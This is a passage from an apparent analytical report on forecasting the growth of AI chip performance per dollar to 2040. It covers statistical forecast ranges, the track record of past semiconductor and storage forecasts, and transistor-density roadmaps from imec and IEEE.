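| Longer 32-bit series, drift 0.27, m = 18 | 4 (1.4 to 10) | about 60 (7 to 450) |

With θ at 0.63, the forecast gives a small chance that a dollar will buy less computing in 2030 than it did in 2025, which could happen if a shortage raised prices.

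The last row uses the 31% annual growth in 32-bit performance per dollar that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's data-center chips since 2007. Over that period, 32-bit speed per chip doubled every 1.67 years and release prices doubled about every five years. The basic calculation for this series, with no carry-over, leaves the bottom of the 2040 range almost unchanged but cuts the top by a factor of about 40. The cut comes partly from the longer record and partly from slower growth, which lowers both the median and the volatility. The 32-bit series misses most of the gain from shorter number formats, so it is better as a cautious alternative than as a replacement.

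### Where the ranges could be wrong

The hindcasts probably understate the risk that progress will stop. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster partway through that record could not have done. Technologies that looked promising and then stalled were therefore more likely to be left out of the test. Lafond and colleagues also warn of a strong sample bias, because their data come from examples that other researchers chose to publish. These biases matter less for a chip trend with a long record of improvement than for a new invention, but that record doesn't show when the improvement will end.

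Most of the evidence also comes from products very unlike AI chips. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 series, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical records stop by 1972 because they come from a book published that year. Only five technologies improved by more than 0.3 a year: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The other 48 improved by 0.12 or less. The volatility assigned to chips therefore depends mainly on five scattered points. At the transistor's rate of improvement, the line gives a volatility of 0.40, but the actual figure was 0.24. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the same points, which gives chips a volatility of 0.26, the lower value in the table.

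The method has no physical ceiling either, because its drift stays the same however far technology has advanced. The main alternative with a ceiling is the S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, lists it as one of three standard shapes, along with exponential growth and experience curves. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and ceilings estimated from that part tend to be too low, so price data alone can't show when progress in chips will level off.

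The wide range covers some of this risk. If growth of 1.4 times a year stopped in 2032, the total gain by 2040 would be about 11 times, just inside the basic 90% range. But the method gives such an outcome a low probability. A forecaster with good physical or economic reasons to expect a stop in the early 2030s should lower the median as well as widen the range.

Some forecasters expect growth to accelerate instead. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* compared the two assumptions in 2023. Exponential growth gave roughly a 10-fold gain in performance per dollar by 2030, while a curve whose growth rate keeps rising gave closer to 1,000-fold. The evidence so far favors ordinary exponential growth. On Epoch AI's series, performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Reaching 1,000-fold would take another 400-fold gain in five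 years, ten times the top of the basic 90% range for 2030.

The effect of the surge in AI chip production on costs is harder to judge, because Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, in constant dollars. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that total AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. When production growth suddenly speeds up, costs should fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues point out that their database has too few departures from steady growth to settle which law is right.

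The Second World War provides a better test, because battlefield needs drove production up and then down regardless of cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected 152 monthly records of labor productivity and data on the unit costs of more than 500 military products. Monthly output of one Ford armored car peaked in September 1943 and then fell sharply, but the labor needed per car kept falling as the total built rose. Overall, production experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the decline in costs, although products varied widely.

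If the same equal split held for chips, doubling the growth rate of cumulative production would raise the drift from 0.40 to 0.60. The median gain by 2030 would then be about 20 times instead of 7, or about 55 times under a pure form of Wright's law. With the equal split, halving the growth rate would lower the drift to 0.30 and the median gain by 2040 to about 90 times, less than a quarter of the basic forecast.

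The surge has not visibly sped up the trend so far, since growth from 2023 to 2025 only matched the nine-year rate of 49%. One possible reason is that AI chips benefit from experience with other advanced chips, whose production has not surged in the same way. Another is NVIDIA's high profit margin. Strong demand can keep prices up while manufacturing costs fall, in which case buyers would benefit only when competition or weaker demand lowers the margin.

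## Checking the record of earlier forecasts

Published forecasts test both a formula, as statistical hindcasts do, and the forecaster's judgment about which quantity to extend and what might stop its growth. In computing, forecasts of the number of transistors on a chip remained fairly accurate for decades, but equally confident forecasts of processor clock speed and disk capacity were wrong by factors of 3 to 20. In both cases, fast growth depended on a physical mechanism that was about to stop working.

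### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, wrote in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that a single chip might hold 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extended a line through just five points, which implied a doubling every year. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports nine doublings in the following ten years instead of ten, so the forecast was about double the actual figure, a small error for a prediction of thousandfold growth.

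In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) slowed his forecast after splitting the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes, a more instructive method than his first straight-line extrapolation. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, finer lines for a factor of 32, and designs that wasted less of the chip's surface for the remaining factor of about 100. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but he thought better design could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

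Moore correctly predicted that doubling would slow to once every two years, but the slowdown came sooner than he expected. According to Mollick (2006), a history of Moore's law, he was counting on a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to keep density rising quickly for a few more years. These memories failed because natural background radiation disrupted them, and the slowdown began almost at once. Over five years, yearly doubling would have multiplied component counts by 32, while doubling every two years multiplied them by less than 6. For DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, Mollick measured a doubling time of 26 months.

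Moore split a trend into its causes and could see that one was running out even though total growth had not yet slowed. The same approach suits AI chips, where shorter number formats are one cause of growth.

Moore's law also held partly because chip makers planned their products around it, an advantage most trends lack. Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002) reported that Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. More than 800 people contributed to the industry's 2001 roadmap, which set out what equipment suppliers would need to deliver and when. The long success of Moore's law is therefore weaker evidence that a trend will continue when no industry is coordinating to meet it.

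### Clock speeds that never arrived

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and for decades manufacturers made processors faster by raising the clock's frequency. Intel's early forecasts of this frequency were too low. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, recalled that in 1989 Intel used 20 years of data to predict that a chip in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and a clock speed of 0.25 GHz (250 million cycles a second). AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* lists the Pentium 4, then Intel's most advanced processor, at 42 million transistors and 1.5 GHz. The forecast was nearly right about transistors, but the actual clock speed was six times the forecast. A later Intel forecast for 2000, in Yu (1996), was still less than half the actual clock speed.

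Gelsinger concluded that Intel had underestimated what its engineers could do. He predicted that chips in 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform a trillion operations a second. The industry roadmap was more cautious, though its clock speed forecasts rose between the 1999 edition (Design & Reuse, *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*, 2001) and the 2001 edition (Kahng, *ITRS-2001 Overview*, 2002). LaPedus (2003) reported in *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* that Intel still expected in February 2003 to ship 10 to 20 GHz chips by the end of the decade.

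The table compares these forecasts with the standard clock speeds of Intel's fastest desktop processors.

| Forecast | Target year | Predicted | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 (Gelsinger) | 2000 | 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz | 6 times too low |
| Intel, 1996 (Yu) | 2000 | 0.7 GHz | 1.5 GHz | 2 times too low |
| Roadmap, 1999 (Design & Reuse) | 2005 | 4.15 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 9% too high |
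| Intel, 2001 (Gelsinger) | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | under 4 GHz | 5 to 8 times too high |
| Roadmap, 2001 (Kahng) | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | under 4 GHz | 3 times too high |
| Roadmap, 2001 (Kahng) | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | about 4 GHz | 7 times too high |
| Intel, 2003 (LaPedus) | about 2010 | 10–20 GHz | under 4 GHz | 3 to 5 times too high |

Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling* compares an Intel chip from 2014 with a Pentium 4 from 2004. The newer chip had about eleven times as many transistors, but its clock was only slightly faster.

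The roadmap figures were partly targets, so scoring them as predictions is a little unfair. Kahng's slides list "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's built-in tensions. But clock speeds grew more slowly than even the slower scenario in the same slides, labeled "without innovation," which had them doubling every six years from 2005 to 2016.

### Dennard scaling and why it ended

For three decades, smaller transistors had been faster without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues described the reason in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains the arithmetic. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor κ, typically 1.4 per chip generation. Then:

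transistors per unit of area rise by κ², or about 2

switching speed rises by κ, or 1.4

energy per switch falls by κ³, or about 2.7

power per unit of area = κ² × κ ÷ κ³ = 1

A chip of the same size therefore holds twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and gives off no more heat. Energy falls so steeply because it is proportional to capacitance (the charge the circuit must move per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of κ and the squared voltage by κ².

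Supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor switches on when its input rises above a threshold voltage, but it leaks some current even when off. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. Designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold. Because the supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for the chip to run fast, it fell slowly or not at all from about 2001.

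If voltage stays fixed, energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ. If clock speed also keeps rising with switching speed, power per unit of area rises by κ² × κ ÷ κ = κ², so it doubles with each generation. The National Research Council puts the practical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per chip, and fast processors were already close to it.

Intel and its rivals had also been roughly doubling clock speeds with each generation, instead of raising them 1.4-fold as Dennard's rules allowed. They did this by designing chips to do less work in each clock cycle. Kahng warned in his slides that this method was nearly exhausted, since each cycle needs some minimum time. The faster clocks had also added to the heat. According to Horowitz and colleagues, power density had risen 30-fold before voltages stopped falling.

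The 2001 roadmap's clock forecast depended on a voltage forecast. Its tables list a 0.6-volt supply for high-performance chips in 2010, but actual chips stayed at about 1 volt. At 1 volt, each switch takes about 2.8 times as much energy, so a chip with the same power budget must run about 2.8 times slower. Dividing the forecast 11.5 GHz by 2.8 gives 4.1 GHz, close to the actual speeds. This rough calculation suggests that the voltage error alone could account for most of the clock error.

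The forecasters knew about the problem but expected engineers to fix it. Dennard had mentioned the leakage in 1974, and Gelsinger warned in the same 2001 paper that forecast 20 to 30 GHz that chip power would become "prohibitively large" if trends continued. LaPedus described one of Intel's hopes, "sleep transistors" that shut off idle parts of a chip, but an Intel researcher expected these to cut total power by only 10% to 20%.

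An error bar of the kind Farmer and Lafond recommend would have helped. Clock speeds had risen 50-fold in the decade before Gelsinger's forecast. Starting from 1.5 GHz, the basic random-walk calculation with ten years of data gives a median of 75 GHz for 2010 and a 90% range of about 6 to 1,000 GHz. The true figure was just below that range. If shocks carry over from year to year as strongly as they did in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, the range extends down to about 2.4 GHz and includes the true figure.

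### When the mechanism fails but the trend continues

Gelsinger's other two predictions for 2010 came true. Intel sold a desktop chip with more than a billion transistors that year. Graphics processors had passed a trillion operations a second by 2008, using hundreds of simple arithmetic units running in parallel at well under 1 GHz. Overall computing performance kept growing, though not through the higher clock speeds Gelsinger had expected.

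The National Research Council estimated that single-processor performance had grown about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and would grow only about 2-fold per decade afterward. Adding processors could make up the difference only where programmers could divide the work among them, and in 2011 the Council saw no good general way to do that. The matrix multiplication in neural networks turned out to be unusually easy to divide, so it gained much more than programs that must run one step after another.

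A forecast for 2040 is safer if it uses a broad measure, such as useful computation per dollar, than if it depends on one way of improving that measure, such as shrinking transistors. A broad measure can still mislead if the workload changes. For example, a 2001 forecast of a trillion operations a second by 2010 would have been correct, but a poor guide to how fast ordinary software would run.

### Limits that engineers did and didn't get around

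Around 2000 the industry worried about a set of limits it called the "Red Brick Wall" because its roadmap marked requirements with no known solution in red. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, the 1999 roadmap warned that the wall could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the date to as early as 2003.

One of the "bricks" was a layer of insulation inside the transistor that was becoming so thin that electrons tunneled through it. Engineers had been testing replacement materials since the mid-1990s. In 2007 Intel began selling chips with a thicker layer of a different insulator, and transistors kept shrinking. The leakage that ended Dennard scaling was equally well known, but engineers found no comparable fix.

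The difference seems to be how much of the technology a limit applies to. Manufacturers could replace an insulator and keep the rest of the transistor's design. The other leakage comes from using an energy barrier to control electrons at room temperature. The National Research Council noted that many proposed successors to the transistor work the same way and would have power limits of their own. This distinction is easier to draw in hindsight, and knowing about a limit early was not enough to tell whether a way around it existed.

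Forecasters have often predicted the end of a technology too early. Mollick describes how the chip industry expected photolithography, the use of light to print circuits, to become useless by the mid-1980s. Some companies spent heavily on alternatives, but gradual improvements kept photolithography in use.

The industry roadmap's 2017 forecast was closer. Merritt (2017) reported in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* that the roadmap's engineers expected shrinking transistors to keep lowering chip costs until 2024. They wrote that the spacing between neighboring transistor gates would then stop shrinking at 24 nanometers, because a smaller gap would leave no room for electrical contacts.

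Shrinking did slow at about that time, but well short of the predicted limit. The gates on TSMC's 3-nanometer chips, which went on sale in 2023, are still about 48 nanometers apart. The hardware commentator who writes as Veedrac reviewed the evidence about two years later in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. In one version of the 3-nanometer process, on-chip memory (SRAM) cells were exactly the same size as in the previous generation. The densest chips gained only about 35% in transistor density. If a new wafer costs 25% more and holds 35% more transistors, the cost per transistor falls by just 7%. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so it's hard to tell exactly when costs stopped falling, but the forecast was about right that the easy savings were ending.

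The roadmap's forecast would have been a poor guide to the price of AI computing. Epoch AI's sales-weighted measure of performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, the period when the roadmap expected savings from shrinking transistors to end. Better chip designs and larger packages can raise performance without smaller transistors.

In January 2019 NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said that "Moore's law has finished" and that progress had slowed to a few percent a year, or perhaps a doubling in ten years. Whether the first claim was right depends on how Moore's law is defined, but the stated pace can be checked against NVIDIA's own chips. The V100 of 2017 had 21 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The B200 of 2024 has 104 billion on each of two pieces of similar size, a fivefold gain in seven years. Doubling every two years would have given an elevenfold gain, so Huang was right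 that the old pace was over. But the actual pace was a doubling about every three years, much faster than he said.

### Disks and memory

The clearest failure was a forecast about hard disks. In 2009 Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and Chang Soo Kim projected that if storage density kept growing about 40% a year, a laptop-size drive with two disks would hold roughly 40 terabytes and cost about $40 in 2020. Such a drive actually held 2 terabytes in 2020 and cost more than $40. The projected capacity was 20 times too high, and the projected price per terabyte was off by even more.

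Most of the forecast's error comes from its assumed growth rate. At 40% a year, capacity per disk would have grown about 40-fold over eleven years, but it grew only about 12% a year, or 3.5-fold in total.

A disk stores each bit in a patch of magnetic grains. If manufacturers make the grains too small, ordinary heat can flip them and erase the data. A harder magnetic material resists the heat, but the drive's write head is too weak to change it. Manufacturers therefore developed drives that briefly heat each spot with a laser during writing. Seagate did not ship such drives in large numbers until 2024, years later than a 40% growth rate required. Meanwhile, laptop makers were switching to flash memory, which reduced the incentive to improve small disks.

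Kryder and Kim's comparison between technologies was more accurate than their numerical forecast. They expected solid-state storage to have trouble matching disks on cost per terabyte by 2020, and disks were still several times cheaper than flash then. But they thought the best challengers were two new kinds of memory, phase-change and magnetic. Neither displaced disks, and flash became the main rival because its manufacturers learned to stack cells in layers.

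Around 2020, KAIST TERALAB, a university lab in South Korea, published a roadmap for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that underestimated how fast the memory would become. It projected that an HBM3 stack would have 1,024 data connections, each carrying 4 billion bits a second, for a total of 512 billion bytes a second. That was only 25% more than the 410 billion of the generation then on sale. The standard HBM3 stacks that arrived in 2022 could carry 819 billion, because each connection ran at 6.4 billion bits a second. NVIDIA ran the five stacks on its H100 more slowly, at about 670 billion bytes a second each, which is still 31% above the forecast. The lab expected connections to reach 8 billion bits a second only with HBM5, but the B200's HBM3E memory reached that speed in 2024. The roadmap's projected capacity of 24 billion bytes per stack was correct for the larger HBM3 parts.

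The same laboratory promotes "Kim's law," announced in 2017 by its director, Joungho Kim, which holds that the number of layers in stacked chips doubles about every two years. Flash memory had 64 layers in 2017, so the law implies about 1,000 by 2025, but the tallest flash chips that year had 321. HBM went from 8 layers to 12 or 16 over the same period, while the law implies 128. The law greatly overestimated layer counts by extending a short burst of growth. The roadmap underestimated speed because it allowed for only a modest increase over the previous generation.

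### Recent forecasts about AI computing

Veedrac's review is useful because few forecasters grade their own predictions. The original essay, from late 2021, argued that AI hardware still had a lot of room to improve. It described transistor density as doubling every 2.5 years with little deviation. At that rate, density should have tripled in four years, but it rose by only about 35%. Veedrac points out that the 2021 starting point, Apple's M1 chip, was above the trend and that chips from the next manufacturing process were about to appear. Even so, he concedes that he should have foreseen how serious the SRAM problem would be.

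The essay was more accurate about quantities that didn't depend on transistor density. It said that companies could build much larger systems and would find the money for them, and they did, although the essay's main example, Tesla's custom AI chip, failed. AI chips improved so quickly through specialized design that Veedrac could no longer separate the effect of density.

DRAM kept improving at about 2-fold per decade, faster than Veedrac had expected. He had overestimated the exotic technologies proposed to replace it, and little more was heard of many of them. He concludes that new nanotechnologies "just have a really, really bad base rate" and that having ten candidate solutions helps less than he had thought. Kryder and Kim also overestimated their preferred challengers to the hard disk.

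jacob_cannell, a reader of the essay, gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of about 100 times. Veedrac, with help from the AI model Claude, estimates a gain of 2.9 times so far at fixed number formats, on course for about 8 times by 2028. A hundredfold gain looks very unlikely. Even a forecast with probabilities needs a precise threshold, because readers could disagree about whether 8 times counts as "about 10".

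Ajeya Cotra's 2020 projection of compute prices has done reasonably well so far. She assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years, and Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* reports that she expected this growth to level off after a roughly million-fold improvement. At that pace, a dollar would buy 4 times as much computation in 2025 as in 2020. The street prices that Patel and Singh collected imply a gain of 1.8 to 3.6 times from NVIDIA's A100 to its B200, or somewhat more after inflation, so the projection is within the range of the evidence. Epoch AI's sales-weighted rate is faster but covers only the last three of those years. Her ceiling is still untested, and it would have little effect on a forecast for 2040 because a million-fold gain takes about 20 doublings, or 50 years at her pace.

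### How often experts are right

Individual examples can support either optimism or pessimism about forecasting, so a few researchers have tried to score whole collections of forecasts. In 2002, Richard Albright assessed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in 1967 as very likely by the end of the twentieth century. Fewer than half of the forecasts were correct and on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications were. Albright attributed the higher success rate in these fields to long, steady improvement in the underlying technologies.

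That result is encouraging for chip forecasts, but it comes from one pair of forecasters and from decades when Moore's law and Dennard scaling both held. Most of the items were also only about whether something would exist. Forecasting that people would have home computers by 2000 is much easier than forecasting the clock speed of those computers.

Carie Mullins and colleagues scored a larger and more varied set of published technology forecasts, in work that began with a study for the US Department of Defense. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, rather than qualitative ones, and when they covered a short range rather than a long one. Expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, while quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when. Many forecasts were too vague to score as written, so the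 researchers also had to record how much interpretation each one needed before they could check it.

Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed this literature in 2019 and concluded that it provides little evidence about how accurate forecasts are ten or more years ahead. Most old forecasts are imprecise and give no probabilities. It is also hard to judge how difficult they were at the time, and a high hit rate means little if the questions were easy. Some forecasters may have cared more about attracting attention or investment than about being accurate. This problem applies to chip companies such as Intel, which had a commercial interest in promising 30 GHz processors.

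Selective memory makes the record look better than it was, as with Moore's law. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He later explained that no product from those years came close to the limit of what was possible, which his line was meant to follow. In 1977 his business partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two widely read magazines without this qualification. Mollick argues that readers therefore believed growth had been unbroken for nearly twenty years, when the missing chips would have fallen below the line. The definition also changed, from the cheapest number of components per chip to the density of memory chips and later to processor speed. If Moore's law can mean whichever of these is still doubling, it cannot be wrong and is of little use for a forecast. A trend line for AI chips needs a fixed definition and a rule, chosen in advance, for which chips count.

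## Testing the chip trend against roadmaps and physical limits

The median forecast of a 410-fold gain in performance per dollar by 2040 assumes that designers will keep finding improvements as large as those of 2016 to 2025. Engineering roadmaps and physical limits give little reason to expect progress to stop before 2030, but they make a 410-fold gain by 2040 look hard to reach. The leading transistor roadmap projects only a tripling of density by 2038, number formats can't get much shorter, and the best estimate of the limit on energy efficiency leaves room for about a 130-fold gain over NVIDIA's B200.

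### Where the gains since 2016 came from

NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 did about 9 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. The GB300 of 2025 does about 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, or roughly 1,600 times as many. Splitting the gain into causes, as Moore did in 1975, gives these approximate factors:

| Cause | Factor, 2016–2025 | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Denser transistors | 5 | About 3 by 2038 |
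| More silicon in each package | 2.6 | Large, but buyers pay for the silicon |
| More arithmetic per transistor | 15 | Perhaps 10 in principle |
| Shorter numbers, 32 bits to 4 | 8 | Two more halvings at most |

The P100 had 15 billion transistors and the GB300's processor has 208 billion, a 14-fold increase that covers the first two rows. Dividing out the other causes leaves the factor of 15, which comes mostly from tensor cores, with smaller contributions from a faster clock and extra circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. Power rose about fivefold, to 1,400 watts. The larger and busier chip couldn't run without this increase, but it isn't multiplied in as a separate factor.

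Gains from shorter numbers are the easiest to rule out for 2040, because 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1 bit. Developers also have to keep models accurate at each step. The 410-fold forecast already excludes this factor of 8 because it adjusts for bit width.

Tensor cores look like another one-off gain. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. They guess that at least a third of these, or about 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800, so a perfectly specialized chip might do ten times as much with the same transistors. Real chips also need control logic and on-chip memory, and NVIDIA has not been closing the gap. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as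 the H100 but does only 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second.

Packages can keep growing for some time. Intel is aiming for a trillion transistors in one package by 2030, about five times the GB300's count. Manufacturers will have to assemble such packages from separate pieces, partly because the newest lithography machines print a smaller area at once. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2022 Edition Lithography* (2022) gives their maximum as 26 by 16.5 millimeters, half the area that current machines can print. But a package with twice the silicon costs more to make, so larger packages raise performance per chip far more than performance per dollar.

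Sustained progress at a fixed number format therefore depends heavily on transistor density.

### Nanosheets, stacked transistors and two-dimensional materials

Voltage on a transistor's gate lets current flow through a channel from the source terminal to the drain terminal. As the channel gets shorter, the gate becomes less able to shut the current off. Chipmakers have responded by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In the FinFETs of the 2010s, the gate covers three sides of an upright fin of silicon. In nanosheet transistors, now entering mass production, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each one completely.

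The next planned design is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Logic circuits pair n-type and p-type transistors, which normally sit side by side with a gap between them. A CFET puts one on top of the other, which removes the gap and shrinks the circuit even if neither transistor gets smaller.

Further ahead, designers hope to replace the silicon channel with a two-dimensional material, one only a few atoms thick, such as molybdenum disulfide. A gate shorter than about 10 nanometers (nm) needs a channel well under 5 nm thick, according to *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026). In silicon at that scale, electrons tunnel directly from source to drain even when the switch is off, and two-dimensional materials suppress this tunneling.

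Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or node, after a length: N2 for 2 nanometers, then A14, A10 and so on in angstroms (tenths of a nanometer). According to SemiWiki, the name once equaled the length of the gate. The name is now a marketing label, and nothing on an N2 chip measures 2 nm. Two physical dimensions are more useful: gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, and cell height, the height of the standard blocks from which designers build circuits. Their product is a common proxy for the area of a piece of logic.

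The table uses the 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian research center that works with most of the chip industry, including TSMC, Intel and NVIDIA. The dimensions come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The last column is N2's area divided by each node's area.

| Node | Date | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
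| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

On imec's dimensions, density rises 3.2-fold in the twelve years from 2 nm to 0.3 nm (A3), doubling about every seven years. If node names were actual sizes, the increase would be 44-fold. Gate pitch stops shrinking at A10, around 2030, and stays at 42 nm until A3. During that period, density rises because cells get shorter, first by having fewer wires run across each cell and then, from A7, by using CFETs.

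These figures cover one layer of logic. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that imec also wants to stack whole layers after 2030, with logic, cache and power circuits each made on whichever process suits them. The roadmap continues until about 2041, when it reaches A2, with channels made of two-dimensional material. Stacking could raise the number of transistors in a package well beyond the table's figures, but manufacturers would still have to make and pay for every layer.

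### How far to trust the roadmaps

The main alternative to imec's plan is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, published by the engineering association IEEE. It also labels nodes by their physical dimensions. In the 2022 edition, the "2.1 nm" node of 2025 is G45M20, meaning a gate pitch of 45 nm and a wire pitch of 20 nm. The "0.5 nm" node of 2037 is G38M16T6, where T6 means six stacked tiers of devices. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023) left the tables unchanged. IEEE has since published a 2024 edition and a 2025 update, which may have different figures.

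The two roadmaps are nearly the same on shrinking, with gate pitch at around 40 nm through the 2030s, but they differ on stacking. Multiplying IEEE's two pitches and dividing by the number of tiers implies about nine times the 2025 density by 2037, compared with 1.5 times without the tiers. The comparison with imec's 3.2-fold gain is loose, because IEEE's label leaves out cell height and imec's cell area leaves out extra layers of logic. Still, most of the difference comes from IEEE's assumption that logic will be stacked in tiers.

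IEEE's own lithographers show how demanding that assumption is. Every added tier needs more printing steps, and a flaw in any of them can ruin the chip. IEEE calculates that defects per exposure would have to fall about tenfold with each node, many times faster than they do now. Heat is another obstacle. Tom's Hardware expects stacked transistors to generate more heat per unit of area and to be harder to cool. The imec figure is the better central estimate, and IEEE's is a reasonable optimistic case.

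CFETs already work on a small scale. Intel showed stacked transistors at a gate pitch of 60 nm in 2023, and a 2024 paper from TSMC, listed by Semiconductor Digest, described a simple working CFET circuit at 48 nm. The 48 nm pitch is close to the 42 nm imec wants for 2033, although a chip needs billions of such circuits to work together.

The A7, A5 and A3 nodes will probably make chips denser without making them faster. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* (2026) reports simulations of a ring of 15 basic circuits at successive nodes. Smaller cells leave less room for the channels, so each transistor carries less current. The goal was only to match the ring's speed on N2, and even this took a new improvement at every step: less stray capacitance at A7, a reshaped gate at A5 and, at A3, different silicon crystal orientations for the two transistors in each pair.

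Two-dimensional materials are much further from production, so a forecast for 2040 shouldn't count on them. Wong and colleagues write that growing the films can take temperatures above 800°C, that transferring them from another wafer causes damage, and that p-type transistors remain clearly worse than n-type ones. The industry also has no reliable way to dope the materials (add the impurities that set a transistor's behavior).

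Past roadmaps suggest that dates for new devices slip. *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an earlier imec plan that had CFETs arriving at A10 in 2028. They are now due at A7 in 2033. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* describes another imec roadmap, which puts A7 in 2034, A3 in 2040 and two-dimensional channels in 2043. These dates mark the end of development, not the start of production. Targets have also loosened. *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, an older imec presentation by Samavedam, gave a gate pitch of 36 to 40 nm for A7 and beyond, while the 2026 roadmap gives 42 nm.

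The expected end of shrinking has also moved later, from about 2024 in the IEEE (2016) roadmap to about 2028 in the 2022 edition. Density may therefore keep growing after pessimists expect it to stop, although more slowly than planners hope.

For 2030, announced products matter more than any of this. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in late 2028, so chips made with it should reach customers in 2029. NVIDIA's March 2025 roadmap listed Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and a new design called Feynman for 2028. AMD has announced its MI400 series for 2026 and MI500 for 2027. AI chips can also gain density in the late 2020s just by moving to processes that already exist, since NVIDIA makes Blackwell on a 4 nm-class process, two generations behind N2.

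Rubin fits the pattern of the last few years. NVIDIA lists it at 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times Blackwell's count. Its 16-bit speed is 1.6 to 1.8 times that of the Blackwell chips, so nearly all of the 16-bit gain came from having more transistors. Its 4-bit speed is more than twice Blackwell's.

### Epoch AI's model of GPU limits

In 2022 Epoch AI tried to turn limits on transistor size into a date and a maximum speed. Its researchers fitted a simple formula to 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021:

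log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

A core is one of the small arithmetic units that a GPU runs in parallel, and the speed is for 32-bit numbers without tensor cores. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed. It also does reasonably well on the H100, a chip it wasn't fitted to, which has 16,896 cores and a 4 nm process. The formula gives 52 trillion operations a second, compared with an actual figure of 67 trillion.

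The study then extended the trends in both inputs until each reached a limit. Process size could not go below about 0.7 nm, not much larger than a silicon atom, and most simulations stopped it below 3 nm. After that, designers could add cores only by using fewer transistors in each. The smallest number of transistors per core in the data was 600,000, and the smallest for chips used in machine learning was around 2.5 million. Across 1,000 simulations of the best GPUs, the median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Speed leveled off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

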